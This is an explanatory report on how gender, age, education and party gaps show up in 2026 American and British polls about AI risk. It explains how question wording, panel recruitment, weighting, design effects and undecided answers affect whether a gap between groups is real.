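# Gender, age and education gaps in how people see the risks of advanced AI

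## What the surveys ask, and how to check that a gap is real

Pollsters ask people how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI), what they expect from it and how far they want governments to restrict it. Many of the questions are about perceived risk, which is how dangerous a person thinks something is, whatever the real danger. Pollsters publish the answers for the whole sample and by gender, age and education. A gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of two groups that gave the same answer.

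The figures behind the common claim that women fear AI more than men often measure something other than fear, though the claim may well be true. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the polling firm Opinium interviewed people in Britain in April 2026. Announcing the results, King's College London called the gender gap "pronounced" and pointed out that 44% of women disagree, and only 18% agree, that AI is positive for humanity. That question is about benefit, so a woman who thinks AI is useless would also disagree, without being afraid of it. The figures in Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) come from a different question, about what Americans expect AI to do to society and to themselves over 20 years.

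To judge the claim, a reader needs to know what the pollster asked and how the pollster found the respondents. The reader can then check whether the gap is larger than the survey's error and how the two groups differ besides gender.

### What pollsters ask

The broadest questions measure general concern. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026), a US research organisation, asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally both. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has hardly changed since. Pew did not specify a danger, so a respondent thinking of job losses and another thinking of fake videos may give the same answer. Small changes in the answer options also affect the results. In the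 AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), likely voters chose between excitement about AI's growth and concern about its risks, on a scale with "totally neutral" in the middle, and 56% were somewhat or mostly concerned. Because the scales differ, the four-point gap between 52% and 56% is not evidence of a difference in opinion.

Questions about expected impact ask for a forecast. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults about "the impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years", and 40% expected a negative impact and 16% a positive one. When asked about the impact on themselves, 31% expected a negative one and 23% a positive one. People can expect harm without worrying about it. For example, an 85-year-old might expect AI to do society great damage by 2046 but not worry because they don't expect to live that long.

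Extinction likelihood is how probable a person thinks it is that AI will end the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters for the magazine *The Argument*. 27% called this outcome likely, but only 6% of the same voters put AI among their two most important issues. Evidently people can think extinction likely without treating it as a pressing concern, so a pollster who asks only one of the two questions cannot infer the answer to the other.

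The wording of likelihood questions varies a good deal. YouGov (2025) asked which threats "are the most likely to cause human extinction" and let respondents pick up to three; 55% picked nuclear war. The answers rank the threats but don't show how likely respondents think each one is, since someone who gives every threat a one-in-a-million chance can still pick three. Rethink Priorities (2023), a US research group, instead set time limits of 10 and 50 years, and asked about worry separately. Numerical answers need caution too. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), which reports an early US survey, covers 15 global risks, each defined as harming at least a tenth of the world's population. The question, printed in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, has a slider from 0% to 100%. Taken literally, the average answers implied that about eight of the 15 would happen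 within ten years, but respondents may have just stayed close to the middle of the scale.

Extinction concern is how worried a person says they are that AI will cause human extinction. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat, 22% not very, 16% not at all, and 18% were not sure. Some people will report how much they worry, given how unlikely they think extinction is. Others will rate how bad it would be if it happened, and for them "very concerned" is the only reasonable answer. Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. In 2023, YouGov found that 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general, but larger shares were concerned about several specific causes of it, including AI. This is inconsistent, since extinction by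 AI is one way of going extinct. The level of extinction concern in any one poll is therefore not very reliable, but comparisons between groups are more so, provided that the groups read the question in the same way.

Some survey questions are about restrictions on AI. Among the AI Policy Institute's voters, 82% agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can show that they control them. Support for a restriction is a poor measure of fear, because people may want one out of dislike for technology companies or trust in regulators. Support also depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute (2026) designed its poll partly to find out whether preferences "survive changes in question wording", and one gender gap did not. When the alternative to a temporary ban on more powerful AI was no regulation at all, 68% of women and 58% of men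 chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, 21% of women and 21% of men chose it.

Acceptance of replacement, which differs from all of these, means judging it permissible or good that AI systems take humanity's place. This judgement is separate from how likely a person thinks extinction is. Someone who expects extinction may still consider it the worst thing that could happen. None of the published questions from the polls quoted above covers acceptance of replacement. The nearest wording comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, which asked visitors to its website, "Do you want superintelligence?" Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms humans at all intellectual tasks, and a person could want that without wanting humanity gone. The 14,866 people who answered were also volunteers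 drawn by a book on the subject, so their answers can't be generalised to a wider population.

### Panels, weights and crosstabs

Most national polls on AI now use panels, which are standing groups of people who have agreed to answer surveys. Pollsters recruit the members of a probability panel by random selection from the population. The respondents in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) all come from one such panel, the American Trends Panel, and Pew interviews some of them by telephone to avoid losing people who are rarely online. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, whose members signed up themselves, and selects and weights respondents to resemble the population.

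How a survey recruits people matters more for AI than for most subjects, because people who join a website to fill in questionnaires may well be more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education. Weighting by age and education would not correct for that difference. Random recruitment reduces the problem but does not eliminate it, since many of the people invited decline.

Weighting works by counting some respondents more than others. If people under 30 make up 20% of adults but only 10% of a sample, the pollster counts each of them twice. YouGov weights by gender, age, race, education, region and several measures of voting, and in its April 2026 poll the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so that one respondent could count for about a hundred times as much as another. This makes the sample look right at a price in precision, because the result now depends heavily on a few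 people. The design effect expresses the price: it is the factor by which weighting increases the variance of an estimate. With weights that average one, it is roughly

design effect = 1 + (standard deviation of the weights)²

YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.809, which gives a design effect of 1.65. Its 1,099 interviews were therefore about as informative as 660 from a simple random sample. Probability panels lose precision too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 US adults on such a panel in June and July, has a design effect of 1.67.

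The gaps come from crosstabs, tables that split a poll's answers by group, with a column for men, a column for women and so on. A poll's headline margin of error applies to the whole sample. The margin for any single column is larger, and the margin for the difference between two columns is larger still.

### The error on a gap

For two separate groups, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(design effect × [p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂])

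where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares, written as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people in them. Each term inside the square brackets is the variance of one group's share in a simple random sample. The variances add up because the groups consist of different people. The design effect then scales the sum up for weighting, the square root turns variance into standard error, and 1.96 standard errors on either side cover 95% of samples. If the gap is larger than the margin, chance in the drawing of the sample is an unlikely explanation for it.

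For a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), YouGov asked 2,064 US adults whether AI will increase, decrease or have no effect on the number of jobs in the United States. The poll is a good example because its published results include the figures used in the formula. The weights had a standard deviation of 0.8, so the design effect is about 1.64.

| Group | Weighted number | Expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
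| Men | 991 | 65% |
| Women | 1,067 | 65% |
| Under 30 | 415 | 57% |
| 30 to 44 | 526 | 65% |
| 45 to 64 | 675 | 70% |
| 65 and over | 442 | 66% |

For both men and women, p(1−p) is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. Dividing this by 991 and by 1,067 and adding the results gives 0.000443. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 0.000726. The square root of that is 0.027, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.053, so the gap is 0 ± 5 points. This rules out a difference of much more than five points in either direction, but a smaller difference is still possible.

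For people under 30 and those aged 45 to 64, the same steps give 0.2451/415 + 0.21/675 = 0.000902, and a final margin of 7.5 points. The gap is 13 ± 7.5, so the true difference is probably between 5 and 21 points. Younger adults in this poll really were less likely to expect job losses, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. People who put crosstabs into an online calculator usually leave out the design effect, which here would give a margin of 5.9 points. A worse mistake is to compare the gap with the published margin for the whole sample, here ± 2.7 points, because that would make a four-point difference between men and women look real.

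If a pollster publishes an overall margin but not the weights, a reader can estimate the design effect as about n × (margin/0.98)², with the margin as a fraction. The AI Policy Institute's margin of 4.2 points on 1,007 voters implies a design effect of about 1.85. Some pollsters publish margins for groups, and the margin on a gap between two groups is then the square root of the sum of their squared margins. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, gives ± 4.6 points for Republicans and ± 4.1 for Democrats in its June poll, so the margin on a gap between them is ± 6.2. Those group margins imply design effects of about 1.9 among Republicans and 3.0 among Democrats, so using a single value for the whole sample is an approximation. Using CBS's weighted group sizes is also an approximation, because n in the formula should be the number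 of people interviewed. If fewer than 415 people under 30 took part, the true margin is wider than 7.5 points.

None of this covers errors other than sampling error, as CBS News states in its notes on method, so the formula leaves out bias in who joins the panel. The age gap in the May poll shows why that matters. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests that younger people may expect fewer job losses because they are more familiar with AI. But a month later Pew Research Center (2026) found that 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, against 74% of those aged 30 to 49, 72% of those aged 50 to 64 and 63% of those over 65. Only the oldest group stands out there. Pew asked about the next 20 years and offered a "not sure" option, which 14% took; CBS set no time limit and offered no such option. The different questions or the different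 panels may explain why the results disagree. It seems wise to check that a gap appears in two surveys before trying to explain it.

### Gaps that mislead

A gap larger than its margin of error can still mislead, and so can the absence of a gap. A missing gap most often misleads because of the ceiling effect: differences between groups shrink when nearly everyone gives the same answer. Suppose that women's odds of worrying about something are one and a half times men's. If half of men worry, 60% of women do, a gap of 10 points. If 90% of men worry, 93% of women do, so the same odds ratio gives a gap of only 3 points. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of women and 47% of men called themselves concerned about AI, but similar shares (85% of women and 87% of men) wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. When more than about 80% of all respondents give the same answer,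 the absence of a gap is weak evidence that two groups think alike.

The same thing may happen at lower levels. In the Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those over 65 expect AI's impact on the country to be negative, a gap of 17 points. On privacy and data security, where 69% of all adults expect harm, the age gap is 8 points. Each gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

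Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, which is a problem for statements that people can only agree or disagree with. The off-switch statement comes with no argument against it and no mention of drawbacks, so respondents have little reason to disagree. Another of the institute's statements says both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it, and 84% agreed, but a voter who accepts only one of these claims can't express that. Support was 65% for a formal safety review of new models, where the pollster set out the case on both sides. The comparison is rough because the policies differ, but one would expect support to be lower when respondents hear both sides. If one group tends to agree more than another, that tendency alone produces a gap. Surveys can address this by using statements that point in opposite directions.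 King's College London did this and found that 41% of the British public agreed that they were afraid of AI, while 24% agreed that it was positive for humanity. A group that scores higher on the first statement and lower on the second is not merely agreeing with everything.

"Not sure" answers can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. On the safety review, 69% of men and 61% of women were in favour, which makes women look less cautious. But 20% of women were not sure, against 10% of men, and women were also slightly less likely to be opposed (18% against 21%). Among those with an opinion, 77% of both sexes were in favour. YouGov's question on extinction concern shows the reverse. Among all respondents, 46% of people without a degree and 43% of people with one were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 22% of those without a degree were not sure, against 10% of graduates, and among people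 who gave an opinion the shares were 59% and 47%. Leaving out the undecided is not automatically more correct, since it assumes that they would split like everyone else if pressed. It is sensible to look at all the answers and to distrust any gap that appears on one side of a question but not the other. This applies to age as well, since the full title of one chart, Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026), describes older adults as "more unsure".

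Small groups are easier to spot, provided that the crosstab prints their size. The AI Policy Institute interviewed 55 Hispanic voters and weighted them to 11% of the electorate, so each counted about twice. Of these voters, 73% wanted the off switch, compared with 89% of white voters, and the margin of error on that 16-point gap is 16 points. Even in AP-NORC's poll of 3,040 adults, any single answer from the 456 independents has a margin of ±6.5 points. Samples usually get too small when someone combines two traits, such as age and gender, and a group of 200 young adults becomes 100 young women.

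Long crosstabs also produce false gaps because they allow so many comparisons. The institute's tables cover 25 questions on AI. For each question, a reader can compare men with women, graduates with others, and every pair of parties, races, age groups and presidential votes, which makes 20 comparisons per question and 500 in all. Even if the groups did not differ at all, about 25 of these comparisons would show gaps larger than their 95% margins. A striking gap that appears on one question but not on related ones is a sign of this error. The problem also affects the CBS example, because the 13-point gap is the largest among the six possible pairs of four age groups. A strict correction for six comparisons replaces 1.96 with 2.64 and widens the margin from 7.5 points to about 10, so the gap still exceeds the margin, but by less.

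Last, a raw gap between two groups may partly reflect other differences between them. Among the voters the institute polled, 44% of men and 31% of women have a college degree, and 27% of men and 43% of women are Democrats, so a gap between the sexes could partly be a gap in education or party. A crosstab allows a rough check for education. Graduates in that poll were 2 points more likely than others to be concerned about AI, and men were 13 points more likely than women to be graduates, so education should make men more concerned by about a quarter of a point (0.13 × 2). It therefore cannot explain why women were 18 points more concerned.

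A multiple regression does this for many traits together, by estimating how much an answer changes with one trait while the others stay the same. Zhang and Dafoe used one in their 2019 survey, which set the early pattern for research on AI attitudes by group. They gave respondents a short definition of AI and five applications drawn at random from a list of 14, such as translation and disease diagnosis, then asked whether they supported developing AI; 41% did and 22% did not. The chapter with these results, the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, first gives the raw shares, including the 35% of women and 58% of people with programming experience who were in favour. Since programmers are mostly men, the gender gap might partly reflect programming experience, and vice versa. In the regression, which included 11 traits, gender, programming experience, income and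 having a college degree each still predicted support. The coefficients are in standard deviations of support rather than percentage points, so they do not show directly how much of the raw gap remained. A regression also holds equal only the traits that the survey recorded, and two people of the same age, income and schooling may still differ in how they feel about risk of any kind.

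## The gender gap: where it appears and where it does not

In American and British surveys from 2026, women expect less good from AI than men do and are more likely to call themselves very concerned about it. On some other questions the gap disappears, and on a few women look less cautious than men. The gap is older than ChatGPT. In Zhang and Dafoe's early US survey, published by GovAI (2019), support for developing AI was 47% among men, 12 points higher than among women. It is less clear what the gap consists of, since more fear, less hope and more uncertainty can all produce similar headlines.

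### Expected impact

In Pew Research Center's February 2026 survey of 5,119 people, 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 11% of women and 22% of men expected a positive one. Most of the others expected equal good and bad effects (31% of women, 30% of men), and the rest were not sure. Chance is unlikely to explain either gap. If half the respondents were women and the design effect was as high as 2, the margin of error would be about 4 points on the 7-point gap in negative expectations and 3 points on the 11-point gap in positive ones.

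The gender gap is larger for positive expectations than for negative ones. Men are twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect, whereas women are only about a fifth more likely than men to expect a negative one. Pew's headline that women are "more negative" is accurate, but "less hopeful" would describe more of the difference. Answers about personal impact follow the same pattern. Among women, 33% expect AI to affect them badly and 17% expect it to affect them well, compared with 27% and 29% of men. Female pessimists therefore outnumber female optimists by almost two to one, while men are about evenly split. Men and women differ in these ways even though they are now equally likely to use chatbots, as *The Gender Gap in AI* (Park, 2026) reports from the same survey.

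The British results look similar. In King's College London's general sample of 2,000 people, 30% of men and 18% of women agree that AI is positive for humanity, while 35% of men and 44% of women disagree. Asked whether AI will improve their own lives, 32% of men and 22% of women agree, while 34% of men and 41% of women disagree. On whether AI is positive for the UK, the gap is 10 points for agreement and 5 for disagreement. If the design effect were 1.7, about the same as in the American panels, each of these gaps would have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. The gaps in agreement are therefore fairly secure, but one or two of the gaps in disagreement are not.

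Women live longer than men, so adult women are slightly older on average, and age could explain some of the gender gap. The separate sample of 1,000 university students gives a rough check, since most students are similar in age and education. Students are much more positive about AI than the general public, but the gender gap among them is no smaller. Among male students, 52% think AI is positive for humanity and 58% think it is positive for the UK, compared with just under 40% of female students on both questions. 57% of male students and 40% of female students think AI will improve their own lives.

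None of these questions is about worry, but King's College London asked 746 parents of children aged 29 or under how they felt about the way AI might affect their children's careers. Among mothers, 56% were worried and 9% were excited, compared with 43% and 22% of fathers. Both gaps are 13 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points for worry. The answers may reflect parents' views of their child's prospects as well as their views of AI, and mothers and fathers of the same child can disagree about both.

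In other Western countries, YouGov finds that men are more likely than women to use AI, but use does not measure perceived risk. The evidence on expected impact therefore comes from two English-speaking countries and may not apply elsewhere.

### General concern

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a random-dial telephone poll of 1,397 US adults, conducted in March. It is useful because it includes questions about both concerns and predictions, and because its respondents had not signed up to an online panel. Its published margin of error of 3.3 points implies a design effect of about 1.6. If half the respondents were women, the margins of error on the gender gaps below are between 5 and 7 points.

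| Answer | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | 44% | 32% | 12 |
| AI will do more harm than good in health care | 53% | 36% | 17 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 61% | 49% | 12 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 69% | 59% | 10 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 75% | 72% | 3 |
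| Businesses are not transparent enough about AI | 77% | 76% | 1 |
| Unwilling to have an AI supervisor | 81% | 80% | 1 |

Women are more concerned than men and also predict more harm, so the table does not support the idea that both sexes expect the same outcomes and women simply mind them more. On health care, men and women lean in opposite directions, with 51% of men and 35% of women expecting more good than harm.

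On these predictions, unlike in the Pew survey, the gender gap is about as large among people who expect harm as among people who expect good. The response options may explain this. Pew let people answer that good and bad effects would be equal, and King's College London let them neither agree nor disagree. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and respondents who wanted another answer had to volunteer it. If women in the middle lean towards harm and men in the middle lean towards good, a survey without a middle option will show more women than men expecting harm, even if a survey with one would show only fewer women expecting good. The size of the reported gap in expecting harm therefore depends partly on whether the pollster offered a middle option.

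The result on jobs is less secure than the table suggests. The May poll by CBS News found no gap on jobs (0 ± 5 points), while Quinnipiac's poll found a gap of 9 ± 6 points. The difference between the two gaps is 9 points, with a margin of error of about 8, so chance alone is a somewhat unlikely explanation. The polls also differed in wording and in how they found their respondents. The gap is larger for workers' concern about their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 39% of employed women and 23% of employed men were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete.

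The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found the largest gap in general concern. In its June poll of likely voters, 44% of women and 23% of men said they were mostly concerned rather than excited about AI. The gap is 21 ± 8 points after allowing for the weighting, which is far too large to be due to chance, even for the most striking result among 25 questions.

Only 24% of men in that poll were somewhat or mostly excited, against 14% of women, while another 25% were "totally neutral", against 15% of women. Men with no strong feeling therefore account for about as much of the gap as men who look forward to AI. Similar shares of men (24%) and women (21%) were only "somewhat concerned", so the difference in concern is in how many people feel it strongly.

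The 21-point figure is only one estimate of the gender gap in the country. Quinnipiac's estimate is 12 ± 6 points, which is statistically compatible because the 9-point difference between the two has a margin of error of about 10 points. The questions also differed. The AI Policy Institute put excitement and concern at opposite ends of one scale, so people who felt both had to decide which was stronger. Quinnipiac asked about them separately, and many people reported both. Among men, 73% were at least somewhat concerned and 40% were at least somewhat excited.

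### Concern and the risk of losing control

In the same AI Policy Institute poll, 83% of women and 84% of men agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Men and women seem to believe the same thing about the risk, but women seem to worry about it more.

The ceiling effect is another possible explanation for the missing gender gap, but it is not enough on its own. With 65% of women and 47% of men at least somewhat concerned, women's odds of being concerned were about twice men's. If women's odds of agreeing with the statement were also twice men's, then with 84% of men agreeing, about 92% of women should agree, a gap of 8 points. The actual gap is −1 ± 6 points.

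Women were more often unsure about the statement than men (11% against 8%) and less likely to disagree with it (5% against 8%). Among people who gave an opinion, 94% of women and 91% of men agreed. If women's odds of agreeing were double men's, about 96% of women in this group would agree, a gap of 5 points. The observed gap is 3 ± 5 points, so the poll is consistent both with no gender gap in belief and with one about as large, in odds, as the gap in concern. Too few people disagreed for any analysis of this question to decide between the two.

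The statement also combines a belief with a demand, while two others in the poll each make a single demand. 5% of women and 10% of men disagreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. 5% of women and 7% of men disagreed with the demand for a guaranteed off switch. Women were less likely than men to disagree with each of the three statements, though the gaps are small. The same people answered every question, so the three results are weaker evidence than results from three separate polls would be.

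Researchers could better test whether men and women differ in worry or in belief by asking how likely people think loss of control is, on a scale with several steps, and asking separately how worried they are about it. The Quinnipiac predictions come closest to this for ordinary harms, and women's predictions there are also more pessimistic than men's. It remains unclear whether men and women differ in worry or in belief about loss of control.

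### Regulation and undecided respondents

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, women look less cautious than men when asked whether they support a particular safety policy, but they usually look more cautious when asked to choose between a strict approach and a loose one. The table gives six of the poll's questions, with women's answers before men's in each cell.

| Stricter option, then looser option | Stricter | Looser | Not sure |
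|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose government safety testing | 55% / 64% | 23% / 22% | 22% / 14% |
| Required or voluntary safety review | 64% / 65% | 17% / 26% | 18% / 9% |
| Formal safety review or light-touch oversight | 71% / 65% | 14% / 27% | 15% / 8% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 68% / 58% | 10% / 26% | 22% / 16% |
| Temporary ban or mandatory safety measures | 21% / 21% | 62% / 70% | 17% / 9% |
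| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI safeguards | 43% / 33% | 40% / 54% | 17% / 13% |

Women were 9 points less likely than men to support government safety testing of AI, with a margin of error of 8 points. Almost all of this gap reflects more women being unsure, and women were no more likely than men to be opposed. Among those who gave an opinion, 71% of women and 74% of men were in favour, a difference well within the margin of error. It would therefore be misleading to report that women are less keen on testing AI, even though a smaller percentage of them said they support it.

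Women are 10 points more likely than men to choose a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems over no regulation, while men are 16 points more likely to choose no regulation. The second gap, which has a margin of error of 6 points, is the more reliable finding. Roughly a quarter of men, but only a tenth of women, prefer no regulation to a ban. The gap in support for the ban disappears when the alternative is mandatory safety measures, so there is no sign that women favour the most drastic policy for its own sake. The results on data centres are less consistent with this, since women are more likely to refuse them even when the alternative includes safeguards. However, people have many reasons to object to a nearby data centre, including electricity bills and noise.

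Women were more often unsure than men on all 25 of the poll's questions about AI, by about 7 points on average. The difference was unusually small on general concern, where 7% of women and 5% of men were not sure. Women in this poll seem to know how they feel about AI about as well as men do, but are less ready to choose between policies. The poll cannot show whether they know less about the policies or are just more willing to admit uncertainty. The 21-point gap in strong concern cannot be explained by more women being undecided, because hardly anyone was undecided on that question.

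Women's greater uncertainty does not fully explain every reversal. 48% of women and 62% of men said the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards. Women were more often unsure (24% against 14%), but also slightly more often opposed (28% against 24%). Among those with an opinion, the gap is still 9 points, about equal to its margin of error. Respondents had just read that such agreements could constrain American companies while China carried on without restrictions, so their answers may depend on attitudes to foreign policy at least as much as on attitudes to AI.

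The same check reveals a gap on regulation that is not visible in Quinnipiac's main figures. Nearly equal shares of women and men think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI (75% and 72%), but only 10% of women think it is doing enough, compared with 17% of men. Among those with an opinion, 88% of women and 81% of men think it is not doing enough. Measured in odds, this gap is about as large as the gap in the share who are very concerned. On transparency and AI supervisors, the gap is small with or without people who have no opinion, so men and women do appear to think alike on some questions about AI.

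### How much of the gap is party?

American women are more likely than men to be Democrats, and Democrats are more concerned about AI than Republicans are. Party differences could therefore explain some of the gender gap. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 43% of women are Democrats and 31% are Republicans, while 27% of men are Democrats and 38% are Republicans.

To see how much this matters, suppose that men and women in the same party are equally concerned. The shares who are mostly concerned are 40% of Democrats, 28% of Republicans and 34% of everyone else. The expected share for each sex is then the average of these three figures, weighted by that sex's party mix:

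women: 0.43 × 40 + 0.31 × 28 + 0.26 × 34 = 34.7%

men: 0.27 × 40 + 0.38 × 28 + 0.35 × 34 = 33.3%

Differences in party alone would produce a gender gap of about 1 point, but the actual gap is 21 points. The effect of party is small because the parties differ by only 12 points and only about one voter in six would have to change party for the men's party mix to match the women's.

Even this probably overstates the effect of party. Women make up 64% of the poll's Democrats and 47% of its Republicans, so Democrats would be more concerned even if party had no effect of its own. With a 21-point gap between the sexes, that difference in membership would account for between 3 and 4 of the 12 points that separate the parties. Using the 2024 presidential vote instead of party makes little difference. 41% of Harris voters and 29% of Trump voters are mostly concerned, and the same calculation gives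 a gap of about 2 points.

The calculation assumes that the gender gap is the same size in each party. If Democratic women were much more concerned than Democratic men, while Republican women and men agreed, "the gender gap" would be a poor description, and only a table of sex within each party would show this. But the average gap between men and women of the same party would still be large, because differences in party mix cannot explain the rest of the overall gap.

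Party matters somewhat more for policy. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to prefer a temporary ban to no regulation (73% against 56%), and the difference in party mix between women and men would account for about 2 points of the 10-point gender gap. Democrats are less supportive of safety testing than Republicans (56% against 65%), perhaps because the question described an effort by the present administration, which 94% of Democrats disapprove of. The difference in party mix therefore lowers women's support for testing, but by less than a point.

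### Extinction

The recent polls that drew attention for their extinction questions offer little evidence on whether the gender gap in general concern about AI extends to concern about extinction. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of adults were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, but those figures combine men and women. *The Argument* has published no open breakdown by sex for the June poll on extinction likelihood that Jain reported, and only paying subscribers can see the full crosstabs. Another large AI survey, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), splits answers by party, AI use and age, but not by sex.

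A gender gap in general concern about AI does not establish the same gap in concern about human survival. In March, 38% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very concerned about AI in general, and the share was 12 points higher among women than among men. In September, 38% were very concerned about human survival, but the matching totals do not mean that the same people were concerned in both cases. A person may be very concerned about AI because of schools and health care, where women's expectations are much worse than men's, and think the idea of extinction absurd.

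In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) polled 2,444 US adults through an online pool and used a statistical model to make the results representative of the population. Women were more negative about AI's overall effects and more in favour of federal regulation and a pause in some AI research. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose the pause. On extinction risk, Rethink Priorities highlighted that older people thought extinction less likely, but it reported no difference between men and women.

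Some of the other answers suggest that women's caution did not come from fear of a superintelligent machine. Women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Only 4% of respondents picked AI as the single most likely cause of human extinction. Men's answers to that question resembled those of Republicans, who picked AI more often than Democrats did (6% against 3%). These shares are too small to support much of a conclusion about men and women, but there is no sign here that women were more likely than men to pick AI.

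Rethink Priorities also examined which beliefs were associated with worry about AI, controlling for age, sex, party and several other traits. Expecting more harm than good from AI was more strongly associated with worry than expecting extinction was, and believing that AI would surpass human intelligence was less strongly associated with it than either. If this holds in 2026, women could be much more worried about AI than men because they expect more everyday harm, even if they are no more likely to expect extinction. However, the analysis shows only an association, and a general dislike of AI could cause both the worry and the expectation of harm.

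In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives and found relatively little variation between demographic groups, which fits poorly with the recent polls. The wording may explain the difference, since a woman who tells a pollster she is very concerned about AI may not think about it day to day. A floor effect is also possible, because 72% of adults worried little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot, which leaves little room for a gap. Or the gap in worry may have grown since 2023. These explanations are hard to tell apart without answers to the same question from a later year.

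There is evidence that concern about extinction has changed along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives at 44%, leaving a gap of 17 points.

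This affects comparisons between men and women too. Suppose women are 10 points more likely than men to be liberal and 10 points less likely to be conservative, and that men and women with the same politics are equally concerned. In 2023 the difference in politics would have made women less concerned by 0.3 points (0.10 × 3), too little for any poll to detect. In 2026 it would make them more concerned by 1.7 points (0.10 × 17). The effect is still small, but the gender gap in extinction concern could shift by 2 points in three years even if men and women with the same politics remained equally concerned.

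## Age: why surveys disagree about whether the young or the old worry more

Two American surveys from the summer of 2026 gave opposite results on age. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey, adults under 30 were 17 ± 11 points more likely than those aged 65 and over to expect AI to have a negative impact on the country. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 49% of voters aged 65 and over were mostly concerned about AI rather than excited, compared with 27% of those aged 18 to 34, a gap of 22 ± 11 points in the other direction. Including people who were only somewhat concerned widens the gap to 32 points (73% against 41%).

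Both results are too consistent to be flukes. Annenberg had asked largely the same people the same question in February and March, when the gap was 21 points (53% against 32%). It also asked about AI's impact on 13 areas, from medical research to children's safety online, and in all 13 the under-30s were more likely than the over-65s to expect harm. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, the over-65s were the more cautious group on almost every question about restricting AI.

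The surveys differ in what they asked, whether they covered all adults or only likely voters, how they found respondents, and how many respondents were undecided.

### The question, the voters and the undecided

Annenberg asked people for a forecast, while the AI Policy Institute asked how they felt. Pew Research Center has put both kinds of question to members of one probability panel. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that adults under 30 are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. But when Pew asked in June 2026 whether people were more concerned or more excited, 55% of under-30s and 59% of over-65s were more concerned, which McClain and Park treat as level. Young adults therefore stand out for their forecasts but not for their concern. This explains why a survey like Annenberg's might show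 a gap where another shows none, but it does not explain a 32-point gap in the opposite direction.

The age gap also depends on the subject of the question. In the Annenberg survey, the gap in expected harm was 32 points for the environment (67% against 35%) and 22 points for education, but only 8 points for privacy. Some of young people's pessimism about AI may be concern about the environment, which a general question about the "risks" of AI might not pick up. Similarly, in Quinnipiac University's March telephone poll, 35% of people born since 1997 and 39% of baby boomers (born between 1946 and 1964) were very concerned about AI, but 58% of the younger group and 36% of the boomers opposed the military's use of AI in surveillance for security purposes.

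The answer options probably widened the age gap in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Only 19% chose its middle option, "totally neutral", while 37% chose Pew's, "equally concerned and excited", so more people with mixed feelings had to pick a side in the institute's poll. If older people with mixed feelings lean towards concern and younger ones towards excitement, the institute's poll would show a larger age gap than Pew's for the same opinions.

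The institute's restriction of its poll to likely voters cannot explain much of the difference from Pew's results. Suppose that half of young adults and 80% of those over 65 are likely voters. For the two surveys to match, 69% of young non-voters would have to be concerned about AI, but only 3% of non-voters over 65. There is also no sign in the institute's poll that less engaged citizens are more worried. Among respondents who had voted for neither Trump nor Harris in 2024, most of whom had not voted at all, only 22% were mostly concerned, the lowest share of any voting group.

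Undecided respondents explain a little more of the disagreement between surveys. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 13% of the youngest group and 1% of the oldest were not sure whether they were excited or concerned. Leaving them out shrinks the age gap from 22 points to 18, with 31% of the youngest and 49% of the oldest mostly concerned. In the Annenberg survey, the two groups were about equally likely to be unsure, and leaving out the undecided hardly changes the gap.

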